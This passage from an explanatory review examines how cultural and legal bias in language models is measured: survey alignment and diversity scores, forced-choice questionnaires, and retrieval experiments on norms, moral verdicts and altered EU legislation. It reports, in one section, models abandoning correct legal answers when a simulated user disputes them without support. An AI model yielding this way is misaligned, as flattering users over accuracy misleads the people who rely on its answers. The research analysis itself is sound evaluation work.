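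*S*(*a*, *b*) = 1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*k* − 1).

For unordered options, *S* is 1 if the answers are the same and 0 if they differ. A model's alignment score is the average *S* between its answers and those of the matching survey respondents. Its diversity score is the average of 1 − *S* between its answers for personas from different countries. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

Fine-tuning raised every model's alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points. But diversity, which had ranged from 17.5 to 31.2, fell below 11 in every model, compared with 37.9 for people. The models used an average of 2.1 to 2.7 different options per question before fine-tuning and 1.1 to 1.7 afterwards, while people used 3.6.

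A model can get a higher alignment score by always giving the majority answer. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B, and nothing in the persona reveals who chooses which. A model that always answers A agrees with 60% of people. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time represents the population better, but it agrees with a randomly chosen person only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

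The scoring doesn't explain every result. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents chose "Trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models always chose "Do not trust very much". Zhang and colleagues suggest that this option is a safe choice because it is close to most people's answers. But always choosing "Trust somewhat" would have earned a higher alignment score, because most respondents chose it.

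Average alignment can also rise while alignment with a particular group falls. For one Nigerian persona, a Qwen model's alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6 after fine-tuning. Reporting alignment for each group would reveal such losses, and comparing the diversity of the model's answers with that of people's answers would reveal the flattening. More diversity isn't always better, since answering at random would also produce diverse answers.

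Low diversity in a model's answers can also make the model look better informed about some countries than it is. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries clustered near the middle of most scales. A country whose people also answer near the middle will seem well represented, even if the model has captured nothing specific about it.

### Biases too rare for the test

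Some biases appear only occasionally, perhaps when a question combines an unusual family arrangement with a particular country. If a bias appears in a share *p* of the relevant cases, the probability that *n* independent relevant items all miss it is

*P*(miss) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a bias appears in 2% of relevant cases, a test with 20 relevant items has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of missing it. With 200 relevant items, the chance falls to about 2%. But relevant items may be only a small fraction of the test. If one question in 50 is relevant, a test needs 10,000 questions to include 200 relevant ones. Even then, the test would produce only about four biased answers, which its makers could easily mistake for ordinary errors. If 100,000 people each asked a relevant question, about 2,000 would receive a biased answer.

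The calculation holds only if the test includes cases in which the bias can appear. If the test's makers filtered those cases out as disputed or culturally sensitive, *p* is zero for every remaining item, and adding more items of the same kind will not reveal the bias.

Test makers can reach 200 relevant items with less work by writing many versions of a case in which they suspect a bias, as the matched-case tests do by changing the parties' names. But these versions are not independent, so if the bias doesn't appear in that case, it may not appear in any of the 200.

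### Multiple-choice scores and legal knowledge

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but a model may answer them correctly for the wrong reasons. Molfetta and colleagues tested this with three law subjects from MMLU (professional law, jurisprudence and international law) and three medical subjects for comparison. In one version, they showed the model only the four options, without the question. In another, they kept the question but replaced the correct option with a statement that none of the others is correct, which became the right answer. The table gives the average accuracy for each set of three subjects.

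| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Flash, law | GPT-OSS 120B, law | Gemini 2.5 Flash, medicine | GPT-OSS 120B, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.3% | 77.6% | 91.7% | 90.1% |
| Question removed | 65.4% | 59.8% | 52.2% | 48.3% |
| No listed option correct | 51.8% | 46.4% | 62.7% | 70.7% |

When shown only the answer options, without the question, both models scored higher on the law subjects than when they had to recognise that no listed option was correct. The reverse was true on the medical subjects. In international law, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84.3% from the options alone, only 5.8 points below its standard score. Guessing would give 25%.

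Molfetta and colleagues conclude that the models exploit patterns in the options and that standard legal scores are inflated. But a legal option is often a complete statement of a rule, so a model that knows the law could instead pick the true statement without seeing the question. The models may also have seen these published questions in training. If any of these explanations is right, a score of 87.3% doesn't show that the model can apply the law to the facts in the question.

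The results with no correct option matter for questions that leave out the country. A user who asks how much notice an employer must give may need to hear that the answer depends on the country, but a model that tends to choose the most plausible rule available may not say so. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because its models had to choose a listed option. Test makers could add "This depends on the country" as an option and check separately whether models say this in free text.

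A test that asks each question only once can also miss how easily a model gives way when a user disagrees. *Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement* used 180 questions, mostly on American law, and had a simulated user repeatedly dispute the answers without giving legal support. The models abandoned initially correct answers in 62.1% of cases. Their first-answer accuracy ranged only from 60.0% to 68.9%, but an index of how readily they gave way ranged from 0.17 to 0.78. A user who wrongly believes that another country's law applies might talk a model out of the right answer in the same way.

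### Questionnaires that force a choice

When researchers give a model a questionnaire written for people, the prompt often forces it to pick an option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined this practice using the Political Compass Test. The test has 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", and four answer options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral one. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, ten used prompts meant to force a choice.

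When Röttger and colleagues left out the forcing instruction, four of their ten models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant gave one only about three-quarters of the time. Most invalid answers said the model had no personal opinions, and 63% gave arguments for both sides. The researchers then forced two models to choose and varied the wording, for example by asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements and a Mistral model to 14. Changing the wording moved each model further across the political map than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

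These models are old, but Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar instability in later ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave five models 180 questions from international surveys and changed only the order of the options or the reply format (a number or the option's text). On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. Reversing the options could therefore make a model's answers look like those of a different culture.

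Adding a neutral option can remove an apparent bias. In an earlier study, researchers used forced choices to argue that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others when it had four options and no neutral one, as in the earlier study, but chose "No preference" in every comparison when they added a fifth, neutral option.

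Each result describes GPT-4o's behaviour in one format, so neither the neutral answers nor the forced ones prove whether it treats people equally. If an aid agency used the model to rank requests from different countries, the model could not answer "no preference" every time, and the leanings from the forced version might reappear. In a conversation about the value of life, the neutral version may better predict its answers.

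The instability therefore weakens findings of no bias as much as findings of bias. A format that pushes answers in one direction can create a lean where there is none or cancel one that exists. Random variation also makes a real difference harder to detect, so a study may find no bias because its results were too noisy. A lean that appears in several formats is more credible. In Röttger and colleagues' tests, both models stayed on the libertarian left under all ten wordings, although their positions moved a great deal. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which models' political leanings kept the same direction across questionnaires.

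The same reasoning applies to the survey comparisons by Zewail, Eriksson, Mohammadi and their colleagues. The finding that models understate differences between societies is fairly secure because different questionnaires and methods support it. A claim that a model is closest to one particular country is much less secure if it was measured with only one prompt.

Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models the way people are likely to use them, varying the wording, and limiting conclusions to the setting tested. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods in advance, so they can't choose the format that gives the most striking result. They also recommend that other researchers then try to overturn the findings.

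### Judgements from members of a culture

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Re³Culture, a dataset that avoids several of these problems. It contains judgements from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with over 150 from each country. Participants chose from a pool of realistic questions on topics such as family and work. They could use a question only if they rated it at least 4 for importance in their culture, for how much their culture's response would differ from others', and for how likely it was to arise in real life.

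For each chosen question, participants ranked the values that mattered, wrote the response they considered right, and listed responses to avoid. They did this once for what they personally thought and once for what they believed their community expected. The dataset covers more than 6,000 questions and keeps each person's answers separate, so researchers can study disagreement between participants.

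Participants also completed a standard values questionnaire, but it was a poor guide to their judgements. When a participant had ranked two values for a specific situation, the questionnaire put them in the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Priorities also changed with the topic. Conformity ranked above self-direction on questions about law and social justice, but well below it on personal life choices. A model whose questionnaire answers match a population's may therefore still give advice that people in that population would reject. However, a language model sorted participants' values into the questionnaire's categories, and its mistakes could have lowered the 53% figure.

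The data also give a reason not to use a single label for each country, because the average difference between demographic groups within a culture (0.306) was nearly as large as that between cultures (0.354). When models played members of the four cultures, their answers varied less than people's and were usually closer to those of adults under 45.

Asking people which of two answers they prefer is a poor substitute for asking about their values. Yao and colleagues analysed the reasons users gave for their choices in PRISM preference data from conversations about values or controversial subjects. In their comments, 11.4% mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. People can also give the same answer because of different values. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation, the first for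 the sake of accuracy and the second to protect public order.

Re³Culture can still miss some of the biases that a curated test misses, because language models screened the questions before participants saw them. One filter removed questions with missing or unclear context, which probably excluded many that depend on an unstated country. Another kept a question only if models gave substantively different responses for different cultures. This filter would remove any question on which models wrongly give every culture the same advice, although a test for cultural bias needs such questions. Showing participants a random sample of the rejected questions, and letting them add their own situations, could reveal such losses.

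## Retrieval experiments on moral judgements and cultural norms

If a model's default judgement leans towards one population, documents about another might correct it. A passage about Korean table manners could give the model information about what Koreans expect of a guest, while a collection of past verdicts could change the model's own judgement of whether a guest behaved badly. Most experiments test the first effect.

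### A curated corpus and web search

In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of answering questions about culture: without documents, with passages from a corpus they had assembled, and with Google search results. They tested the corpus with Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and a small OLMo 2 model, but could test search only with Gemini because the other two models' interfaces did not offer it.

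The corpus combined four sources.

| Source | Content | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| CultureAtlas | Summaries of Wikipedia articles on cultures and norms | 239,376 |
| Cube | Names of landmarks, art forms and dishes from eight countries | 198,896 |
| CultureBank | Practices described on TikTok and Reddit | 22,990 |
| SeeGULL | Stereotypes of nationalities | 6,871 |

For each question, software retrieved five entries. In one version, the model received all five. In another, it first discarded any it judged irrelevant.

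The first test used about 34,000 multiple-choice questions on everyday life in ten countries. Search raised Gemini's accuracy on questions about Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%, while the best version using the corpus reached only 62.9%. One question asked for Ethiopia's most popular sports team. Gemini chose Real Madrid without documents, but with search it chose the correct option, "coffee", meaning the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club. Some versions using the corpus also got this right, although none of the entries they retrieved mentioned the club.

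Averaged across the three models, accuracy with the best version of the corpus was not significantly higher than with no documents. Gaps in the corpus help explain its weaker results. Cube supplied more than two-fifths of the entries, but only one of its eight countries, the United States, was among the ten tested. About 19% of the CultureAtlas entries and 25% of the CultureBank entries were also about the United States.

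The second test used about 2,600 short stories. For each one, the model judged whether a character's behaviour was acceptable in a named country. Some prompts also stated the value to follow, such as modesty. Search improved Gemini's answers with and without the stated value. The corpus helped GPT-4o mini when the prompt gave only the country, but this model did best without documents when the prompt also gave the value. The retrieved entries often matched only the country or only the situation. Such entries may distract the model more than they inform it once the prompt states the relevant value.

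Search worsened results on the third test, which measured stereotyping. A typical question described someone as "a fighter" and offered four nationalities, one of them stereotypically linked to that description. The only correct response was a question mark, meaning "unsure". Gemini did best on this test without documents, and with search it chose the stereotyped nationality much more often.

The curated corpus did not have the same effect, even though it contained thousands of stereotypes. Across the three models, answers avoided stereotypes significantly better with one version of it than with no documents. Each of its stereotype entries begins "One stereotype of", which may have signalled to the models that the idea was a stereotype, whereas a web page can present the same idea as fact. The researchers did not test this explanation.

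### Knowing about a culture and writing like a member of it

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also turned ten of the questions into requests for stories, such as one about people of different ages eating together in Mexico. Nine people from each of the ten countries rated Gemini's stories from 0 to 4 for how culturally informed they were, without knowing which method had produced them. Ratings did not differ significantly between the three methods (*p* = .827).

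A small sample probably does not explain this result, because with 90 raters judging 30 stories each, the study had at least a 99.8% chance of detecting a moderate effect. However, search sometimes led Gemini to summarise a topic instead of telling a story, and raters marked these answers down. These lower ratings could have hidden a real improvement in cultural detail. In the Mexican example, both retrieval methods produced stories with many specific dishes and games, while the story written without documents was more generic.

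The researchers distinguish cultural knowledge from cultural fluency. A model shows knowledge when it picks the right fruit from a list of four, and fluency when it writes about a meal as someone who grew up with such meals would. In their experiment, they found that search improved knowledge but found no improvement in fluency.

Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, found almost the opposite pattern. Their corpus contains chains of actions for five countries, such as a person in Indonesia looking for breakfast, choosing a side dish and ordering from a food stall. They retrieved a relevant chain and gave it to three small models as material for a story in English. Two raters scored each story from 1 to 10 for cultural relevance. Scores rose for every model in all three countries tested (China, Indonesia and Egypt), by an average of 1.1 points. A Llama model's stories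 set in Egypt improved the most, from 6.3 to 8.7.

The best version of the corpus raised multiple-choice accuracy by an average of only 1.2 percentage points on questions about Indonesia and 0.4 on questions about the Arab world.

The form of the documents may explain part of the contrast, because a chain gives a story a sequence of events, while an isolated fact adds only a detail. But Tonga and colleagues had far fewer raters, and their results for stories in the local languages were more mixed. GPT-4o also generated their entire corpus, so the gains show that text from a larger model can help smaller ones, though it may also contain the larger model's errors. When people from each country checked the corpus, they considered 57% of the English entries about Egypt specific to Egyptian culture, but only 13% of the Arabic ones.

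### Predicting answers from similar people

Retrieved material can also describe individuals. *ValuesRAG* (Seo, Yuan and Bu, 2025) used retrieved profiles of similar people to predict how a particular person had answered a survey. Its corpus came from 97,221 respondents to the World Values Survey. The method has five steps.

1. **Summarising values.** A language model summarises each respondent's answers to 207 questions about values, first by topic and then in a single paragraph.
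2. **Summarising demographics.** The model writes a second paragraph on the respondent's country, age, sex, education, religion, work and so on.
3. **Matching.** For a new person from a different survey, an embedding model compares that person's demographic summary with those in the corpus and selects the 100 most similar respondents.
4. **Reranking.** A reranker picks the top three, who go into the prompt with summaries of their values.
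5. **Answering.** The language model identifies the closest match, infers how the new person would respond, and chooses an option.

The researchers tested the method on six regional surveys. They reduced each answer to one of two sides, roughly "agree" or "disagree", and counted how often the model's side matched the person's. The table gives the results for GPT-4o mini. The examples in the fourth and fifth columns are five answered questions, chosen at random.

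| Survey population | Question only | Demographic description | Five examples | Description and examples | ValuesRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 55.7% | 57.4% | 52.7% | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| United States | 60.3% | 75.6% | 65.4% | 72.9% | 77.8% |
| China | 40.2% | 48.1% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 53.9% |
| India | 61.1% | 61.6% | 58.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Latin America | 42.0% | 47.4% | 42.2% | 44.1% | 50.3% |
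| Africa | 39.2% | 55.6% | 42.6% | 53.1% | 59.5% |
| Average | 49.7% | 57.6% | 51.2% | 57.2% | 62.0% |

ValuesRAG scored 12.2 points higher on average than asking the model the question alone, but 7.9 of those points came from telling the model who the person was. The retrieved profiles added the other 4.3. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, ValuesRAG led the best alternative by 3.2 points.

Some of these scores are near the 50% expected from guessing between two sides. In Latin America, GPT-4o mini with ValuesRAG was right 50.3% of the time, and Gemini 47.1%. The study did not compare ValuesRAG with the simple rule of always giving the most common answer in the person's country, so it is hard to tell how much the profiles add to knowing local opinion.

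The method relies on similar people because the model is prompted to base its inference on the closest match. Most of the benefit came from very few profiles. With GPT-4o mini, average accuracy was 60.8% with one profile, 62.0% with three, and 60.7% with ten.

However, the model cannot always copy an answer. In one case, it had to predict whether a 63-year-old Protestant man in the United States thinks premarital sex is wrong. The search found three white American men aged 60 to 65. The value summaries shown for two of them mention family, faith and politics, but not sex, so the model had to infer the man's view from the general values of similar people.

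Even accurate information about a person may not help a model much. In a separate test, Seo and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a summary of a respondent's own values and asked it to predict that person's answers to other questions. It was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 67.5% when given only a demographic description.

Two further comparisons would show how much the matching and the model's reasoning contribute. To test the matching, researchers could replace the matched profiles with those of random people from the same country. To test the model's reasoning, they could leave out the language model and use the closest respondents' actual answers wherever the same question appears in two surveys. If either version did as well as ValuesRAG, the part it replaced would be adding little. Whatever the results, ValuesRAG is likely to give the majority's answer for a person who disagrees with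 most people of the same age, religion and class. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that matching on demographics risks reinforcing stereotypes.

### Retrieval compared with prompting and examples

The ValuesRAG study picked its five examples at random but searched for profiles that fitted each person, so its weak results for examples do not show that examples are a poor method. Examples chosen by a similar search might have done better, but the two methods would then be nearly the same.

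*Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and Sang, 2025) compared ways of using survey answers in prompts. It used World Values Survey data from 18 countries and tested three models that write out their reasoning before answering. For each country and topic, the researchers took the most common answers to five questions. In one condition, the prompt included answered survey questions as examples. In another, the model first turned the five answers into written norms, such as a statement that Americans hold core beliefs about God and life after death, and then used those norms to answer new questions on the topic. The topic determined which norms the model received, so no search was involved, but the norms were added to the prompt just as retrieved passages would be.

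The table shows how close each model came to the majority answers. A score of 100 would mean that the model always chose the majority answer.

| Model | Country named, no other help | Survey examples | Norms written from the topic alone | Norms written from survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 61.22 | 60.38 | 61.19 | 61.66 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 64.13 | 62.05 | 64.77 | 65.80 |
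| Qwen, 14 billion | 65.55 | 67.21 | 66.40 | 68.24 |

Norms written from survey answers improved all three models, but examples made the two smaller ones worse. With an example, the model has to work out what one question implies about another, which a norm states directly. Norms that the models wrote from the topic alone helped less, so the survey answers contributed to the improvement. But the gains were small, at most 2.7 points, and statistically significant only for the two larger models. For the smallest model, fine-tuning on reasoned answers did better than any change to the prompt.

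Wang and colleagues found that norms ranking all the options by popularity were less useful to every model than norms giving only the most common option, even though the rankings contained more information.

Asking a model to reason step by step takes less work than building a corpus, but it cannot supply missing facts. In tests by Tonga and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning lowered average accuracy by 3.8 points on the Indonesian questions and 4.6 on the Arab ones, while the best retrieval method raised both slightly.

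### Relevant knowledge or moral vocabulary?

Retrieved moral text may improve a model's answers through its content, or only by making the model focus on moral terms. To separate these effects, Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge*, replaced the retrieved entries with random ones from the same corpus. The task was to read a sentence from a news article or political manifesto and identify which of 19 values, such as tradition or concern for others, it expresses.

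The corpus had only 58 entries, which define the values, explain how to apply them and contrast similar ones. Software retrieved two entries for each sentence. The researchers scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each value, so rare values count as much as common ones. Retrieval raised the scores of all five models by 0.013 to 0.030.

The total gain has two parts:

gain = (random entries − no entries) + (retrieved entries − random entries).

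The first part measures the effect of reading any text from the corpus, and the second measures the effect of relevance. The researchers ran this check on Gemma, a general language model not trained on the task, and on DeBERTa, a much smaller model that they trained for it. These are the results when each model also saw the text around the sentence, up to the full article.

| Model | No entries | Random entries | Retrieved entries |
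|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.181 | 0.182 | 0.202 |
| DeBERTa | 0.285 | 0.311 | 0.314 |

Almost all of Gemma's gain came from the entries' relevance, while DeBERTa gained almost as much from entries that weren't chosen for relevance. The same 58 entries recurred throughout DeBERTa's training, so it could learn the definitions whichever ones it was given. Gemma is the closer comparison for a chatbot that works from a user's documents without further training, and its result suggests that finding the right passage matters.

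Relevant passages also caused errors. Among the sentences for which retrieval changed DeBERTa's answer, 23% became fully correct and 20% stopped being correct. In one article, a minister argued that a country needs immigration to sustain its living standards. Using the rest of the article and retrieved entries on the security of society, the model correctly identified security as the value. It then wrongly added security to another sentence in the article, where an official said that the authorities must handle irregular arrivals better. The entry had the right topic, but the sentence expressed respect for rules. A clause retrieved from a code of ethics could mislead a model in the same way if it covers the question's subject but concerns a different principle.

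Yeste and Rosso tested whether models recognise values in other people's writing, not the models' own judgements. Their best score was 0.314 out of 1, so the task remained difficult even with retrieval.

### Retrieving written norms

*RoTRAG* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) used retrieved norms to judge how harmful a conversation is. Its corpus has about 578,000 rules of thumb, each paired with an action. A typical rule is that people should forgive others who have to change their plans. As a conversation proceeds, a small classifier checks whether the previous rule still applies. If it does not, software finds the five most similar actions in the corpus, and the language model writes a new rule using the rules paired with those actions as a guide. The model then rates the harm using the rules so far.

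On a test with 25,000 items rated from 1 to 5, GPT-4o mini matched the human label 40.2% of the time with RoTRAG, compared with 37.2% with a simple prompt, 36.3% when told to reason step by step, and 29.7% when given the role of an evaluator. Another method, RADAR, did better than RoTRAG, at 42.2%. With a Qwen model, RoTRAG's lead over the simple prompt was larger, at 39.3% against 31.4%.

The researchers emphasise an average relative F1 gain of around 40%, but that figure is doubtful. In nearly all of RoTRAG's results, recall equals accuracy, which happens when each category counts in proportion to its size. In the GPT-4o mini baselines on the second dataset, recall is far below accuracy, which suggests that every category counted equally. F1 scores averaged in these two ways are not comparable. Accuracy on the second dataset rose only from 26.1% with the simple prompt to 26.3% with RoTRAG.

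The study also leaves open whether the corpus caused the improvement. When the model wrote a new rule at every turn, accuracy on the first test fell back to 37.5%. When it wrote new rules at randomly chosen turns, as often as the classifier would have, accuracy was 40.0%, almost the same as with the classifier. Writing fewer rules therefore helped, perhaps because unnecessary ones obscured the main problem. But every version retrieved rules from the corpus. A version in which the model wrote rules without seeing any others would show what retrieval added.

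The origin of such rules also affects the verdict. *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), an early collection of rules of thumb, took about 30,000 situations from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole and 32,000 from a confessions forum. It did not use the r/AmItheAsshole votes on who was in the wrong, which a later study used as its standard.

### Verdicts from similar cases

On r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict in their lives and ask whether they were at fault. Boraske and Burns (2025), in *Context is Key*, used about 50,000 of these conflicts to test whether retrieval could bring GPT-4o's verdicts closer to the forum's. For each new conflict, their system found the most similar posts and gave them to the model one at a time so it could revise its judgement after each. The system agreed with the forum 83% of the time and did better than GPT-4o without retrieval. The share of toxic responses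 also fell from 22.53% to almost zero, though a less toxic tone does not by itself make a verdict more accurate.

The system's Matthews correlation was much less impressive, at 0.469. This measure shows how well two sets of yes-or-no verdicts agree once the frequency of each verdict is taken into account. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and −1 for complete disagreement. Let TP be the number of posters whom both the model and the forum blame, and TN the number whom both clear. FP is the number whom only the model blames, and FN the number whom only the forum blames. Then

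MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Assuming there were two possible verdicts, an accuracy of 83% would give a correlation of at least 0.66 if the forum had blamed exactly half of the posters. The correlation was 0.469, so one verdict must have been more common than the other. The two made-up sets of results below, each for 200 conflicts, fit the published figures.

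| | Forum blames 40 posters | Forum blames 30 posters |
|---|---|---|
| Both blame (TP) | 23 | 21 |
| Only the model blames (FP) | 17 | 25 |
| Only the forum blames (FN) | 17 | 9 |
| Both clear (TN) | 143 | 145 |
| Accuracy | 83% | 83% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Accuracy of clearing everyone | 80% | 85% |

In the first case, the model misses 17 of the 40 posters whom the forum blames. In the second case, a program that cleared everyone without reading the posts would be more accurate than the model. The correlation of 0.469 shows that the system distinguished between conflicts, but much less reliably than "83% accuracy" suggests.

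### Whose morality the forum represents

*Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) explains that the forum's commenters tag their judgements, for example as "the poster is at fault" or "everyone is at fault", and other users vote the comments up or down. After 18 hours, a program adopts the tag in the highest-scored comment as the official verdict, which may differ from the majority view. If 60 out of 100 commenters blame the poster but the highest-scored comment is a witty defence, the verdict clears the poster.

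The verdict also hides disagreement. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected many people's judgements on each of 1,618 real dilemmas and found that models reproduced them only where people largely agreed. Researchers often simplify the verdicts further. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), for instance, combines "the poster is at fault" with "everyone is at fault", so the combined label no longer shows whether the other people involved were also judged to be at fault.

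The judges are people who choose to read, comment and vote on an English-language forum, and they usually hear only one side. *Uniquely positioned to shed light everyday moral dilemmas*, a post on the website MetaFilter, quotes a study in which a representative sample of 510 Americans reported dilemmas similar to those on the forum. This supports using the forum as a source of typical American dilemmas, but it does not show that Americans in general, let alone people in Ethiopia or Indonesia, would reach the same verdicts.

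Making a model agree more with the forum could therefore replace one group's standards with another's. *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios* (2025) tested five models on 847 of the forum's posts and found them consistently more lenient than its users. Retrieving similar cases might make a model harsher and raise its agreement with the forum, but this would improve its verdicts only if the model was too lenient, not if the forum is too harsh. The study also found, as Farid and colleagues did, that translation could change a model's verdict, so a system tested only in English might behave differently in other languages.

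### Describing a norm and judging by it

There is moderately good evidence that retrieval improves a model's knowledge of norms. Retrieval can supply facts that the model lacks, as it did for Ethiopia, and can make its predictions of survey answers somewhat more accurate. Both benefits depend on a corpus that covers the population and a search that finds the relevant entry.

The evidence on verdicts is weaker. Boraske and Burns and the RoTRAG study both measured agreement with one set of human labels. Neither compared populations, so neither shows that retrieval reduces cultural bias in a model's own judgements. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that matching human judgements may be an inadequate test of moral competence.

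A more direct experiment would give a model the same dilemmas with two corpora, one of Nigerians' judgements and one of Americans'. Researchers would ask the model what most Nigerians think of each case and, separately, whether the person acted rightly. The Nigerian judgements should improve its answer to the first question. If its answer to the second question also matched whichever corpus it received, retrieval would have replaced the model's default standards with those of whoever chose the documents.

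## Retrieval experiments on legal questions

Documents can settle legal questions more often than moral ones, but only if they apply to the case. A real statute leads to a wrong answer if it comes from another country, has been repealed, or has an exception that covers the case.

### Correct and altered EU legislation

Molfetta and colleagues created 1,127 multiple-choice questions to measure how models use legal documents. Each question is about how one EU legal act affects another, with both acts taken from EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database. The questions are divided equally among seven kinds of relationship, such as one act repealing another, extending its validity or correcting an error in it.

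Models answered each question under three conditions: with no documents, with both acts in the prompt, and with altered versions of both acts in the prompt. To make the altered versions, another model changed details such as dates or scope so that the text pointed towards a wrong option without stating it. Whenever the prompt included documents, it warned that they might be incomplete or incorrect and allowed the model to rely on its own knowledge.

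In one question, the model had to choose which regulation governed saithe fishing and which governed herring fishing in December 1983. A new regulation had changed the rules for saithe but left herring under an earlier one. The altered version added the word "uniform" to the title, inserted a clause applying the regulation to all fishing voyages completed from its publication onwards, and moved the herring provisions elsewhere. A model that follows this text will conclude that the new regulation covers both fish.

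The researchers ran a similar test with questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Law, no documents | Law, correct documents | Law, altered documents | Medicine, no documents | Medicine, correct documents | Medicine, altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 4 billion parameters | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
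| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 11.9 |
| Mistral 3, 14 billion | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 80.7 | 82.9 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 18.8 |

The correct acts raised the accuracy of the larger GPT-OSS model by 29.9 percentage points and Gemini's by 27.0. With the altered acts, both models scored well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the altered text steered them towards particular wrong answers. The larger GPT-OSS model's accuracy fell from 62.6% without documents to 13.4% with the altered acts, so it must have gone from right to wrong on at least 49.2% of the questions, nearly four-fifths of those it had answered correctly without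 documents.

Small changes to the text caused much of the loss in accuracy. When the researchers altered 20% of it, the smaller GPT-OSS model's accuracy on the legal questions fell from 88.4% to 35.7%.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models over-trust false authority more in law than in medicine. The results for the two GPT-OSS models support this, since both still answered more than half of the medical questions correctly when given altered documents. But four of the other five models did worse with altered medical documents than with altered legal ones.

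The correct documents helped much less in medicine, adding 2.3 points for the larger GPT-OSS model and 2.8 for Gemini. This comparison is uneven too, because the legal documents were the acts the questions came from, while the medical ones were background passages written by a model. The models also had less room to improve in medicine.

Following an altered document can be reasonable. If a clause applies a regulation to all fishing voyages, a lawyer who has only that text might also conclude that the regulation covers herring. To reject the clause, a model would have to know the original or notice a contradiction. The experiment therefore shows how strongly the answers depend on the supplied text, but is weaker evidence that models reason badly about law.

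### Three measures of reliance on documents

Molfetta and colleagues summarise these results with three indices. Let *N* be the share of correct answers with no documents, *C* the share with correct documents and *A* the share with altered ones. The indices are

grounding inefficiency = 1 − (*C* − *N*) / (1 − *N*),

parametric override = 1 − (*N* − *A*) / (1 − *A*),

citation sycophancy = 1 − (*C* − *A*) / (1 − *A*).

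For the larger GPT-OSS model on the legal questions, *N* is 0.626, *C* is 0.925 and *A* is 0.134.

| Index | Calculation | Result | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding inefficiency | 1 − 0.299 / 0.374 | 0.20 | Low |
| Parametric override | 1 − 0.492 / 0.866 | 0.43 | High |
| Citation sycophancy | 1 − 0.791 / 0.866 | 0.09 | High |

The last two measures have confusing names, because a high value sounds bad but is good. A parametric override of 1 means that the model did as well with altered documents as with none. A citation sycophancy of 1 means that it did as well with altered documents as with correct ones.

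Each index simplifies to a ratio of two error rates:

grounding inefficiency = (1 − *C*) / (1 − *N*),

parametric override = (1 − *N*) / (1 − *A*),

citation sycophancy = (1 − *C*) / (1 − *A*).

The larger GPT-OSS model's grounding inefficiency of 0.20 therefore means its error rate with the correct acts was a fifth of its error rate without them. The formulas also show that citation sycophancy is the product of the other two indices (0.20 × 0.43 ≈ 0.09), so it adds no information beyond them.

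A model can get a worse citation sycophancy score by making better use of correct documents. Llama scored 0.47 and the larger GPT-OSS model scored 0.09, mostly because Llama had a 32% error rate with the correct acts, compared with 7.5% for the GPT-OSS model. Llama also resisted the altered acts somewhat better, but if the larger GPT-OSS model had matched Llama's accuracy on them, its score would have risen only to 0.11. Molfetta and colleagues cite the lower scores of larger models as evidence that these models resist false authority less. The accuracy figures are a better guide, and apart from Llama's, they range only from 13.4% to 20.3% with the altered acts.

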